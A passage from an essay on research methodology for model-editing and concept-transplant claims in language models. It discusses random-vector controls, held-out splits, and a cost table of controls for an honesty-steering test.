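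    U, _, Vt = np.linalg.svd(X.T @ Y)
    Q = U @ Vt
    assert np.allclose(Q.T @ Q, np.eye(768))
    assert score(X, Y) > 0.98
```

A test that checks only for a valid rotation and a high score should pass even when `X` and `Y` are unrelated noise. A programmer could instead require the transplant to beat 19 random edits on held-out concepts, and passing that test would be evidence that the transplant works. Model Surgery doesn't describe what its tests check.

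General web searches find no paper, repository, log or patent text supporting the page. The company describes its technology as patent pending, so a search of patent databases might find an application, but a recent one may not appear because patent offices usually publish applications only after 18 months. *Model Surgery* (Wang, Yue and colleagues) describes a way to change a model's behaviour by editing its parameters, but the paper's only connection to the company is the name.

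None of these omissions shows that the claim is false. Advertisements rarely report controls, and the company may have run all of them. As it stands, the claim doesn't reach even the exploratory grade, because outsiders can't tell what the company measured. Releasing one recipient model before and after a transplant would change that. Outsiders could have both versions write text, compare them with randomly edited versions whose edits are the same size, and judge the result without learning the company's method.

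### The case against strict standards

Critics of such standards have three good arguments. The first is that reruns require compute. A rule requiring several pretraining runs would exclude nearly everyone outside the largest companies, and the excluded work would not necessarily be the worst.

Early work needs looser requirements, because each added requirement rejects some real effects. Suppose a transplant works and each of five independent tests has an 80% chance of detecting it. The chance that it passes all five is $0.8^5$, or 33%, so a reviewer who insists on all five would reject about two-thirds of the transplants that work.

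Finally, a control can be badly chosen. If the harbour team used a vector for *coast* as its unrelated concept, boats would appear in the control stories too, and a successful transplant would look like a failure. A control can also be too easy to beat, for example when a random vector hardly changes the recipient.

Pretraining is expensive, and no experimental design avoids that expense. But a random-vector baseline needs no training, so the expense doesn't excuse leaving it out. Sadeghi and Becker show how much a team can do with fixed models. They set their criteria before the experiments, chose the best direction on one part of the data and required its advantage to hold on another.

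Grading claims addresses much of the second argument. An exploratory result can still be published, attract follow-up work and turn out to be right. The grade only limits what others should build on it. Reviewers have to accept papers labelled as exploratory, or authors will have a strong reason to overclaim. The 33% figure is also a reason to ask for a few well-powered tests of the most likely alternative explanations, rather than every test a reviewer can think of.

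Teams can guard against bad controls by writing down which explanation each control is meant to exclude, and by checking that the test can succeed. The recipient's own vector should pass the test. If it fails, as it did in ConTrans's tuned 13B models, the team should fix the test before interpreting the transplant.

Sadeghi and Becker also offer a better way to match a control to the real edit. They measure how much each edit changes the model's next-token probabilities on neutral sentences, and compare the real direction with a random one at the same amount of change. They caution that edits matched this way may still disturb the task by different amounts.

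Sometimes the published data already include a control. When Sadeghi and Becker steered three models towards saying "unknown", refusals rose by 18 to 44 percentage points on questions where the model's wrong answers varied between attempts, but by only 2 to 5 points where it kept repeating the same wrong answer. A vector that made the models say "I don't know" to everything would have raised refusals equally on both kinds of question.

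### Which controls to run first

For the ConTrans honesty test with one recipient, the costs would be roughly these:

| Control | Cost | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Compare with the guessing rate | None | The edit only scrambled the answers |
| Shuffle the pairs and refit the map | Minutes, with saved activations | The map fits any pairing equally well |
| Recipient's own vector at equal disturbance | 817 questions | The test can't detect a working vector |
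| Make the vector from half the questions, test on the rest, then swap | 817 questions | The vector fits the test questions |
| Five new text samples for the map | 4,085 questions | The choice of texts was lucky |
| Ten unrelated concepts through the map | 8,170 questions | Any meaningful direction works |
| 19 random vectors | 15,523 questions | Any push of this size works |
| Retrain the donor's alignment with new seeds | Several fine-tuning runs | This donor is unusual |
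| Pretrain both models again | Out of reach for most teams | These two models happen to match |

The checks up to and including the random vectors take about 29,000 multiple-choice questions in total and require no training of either model. The control that takes the least work is not always the most informative. For ConTrans, the split of the questions and the random vectors come first, because overlap with the test and a general disturbance to the model are the most likely alternative explanations for the gain. If the 15,523 questions for the random vectors are too many, the team can keep all 19 vectors and test each on the same random sample of 200 questions, which takes 3,800.
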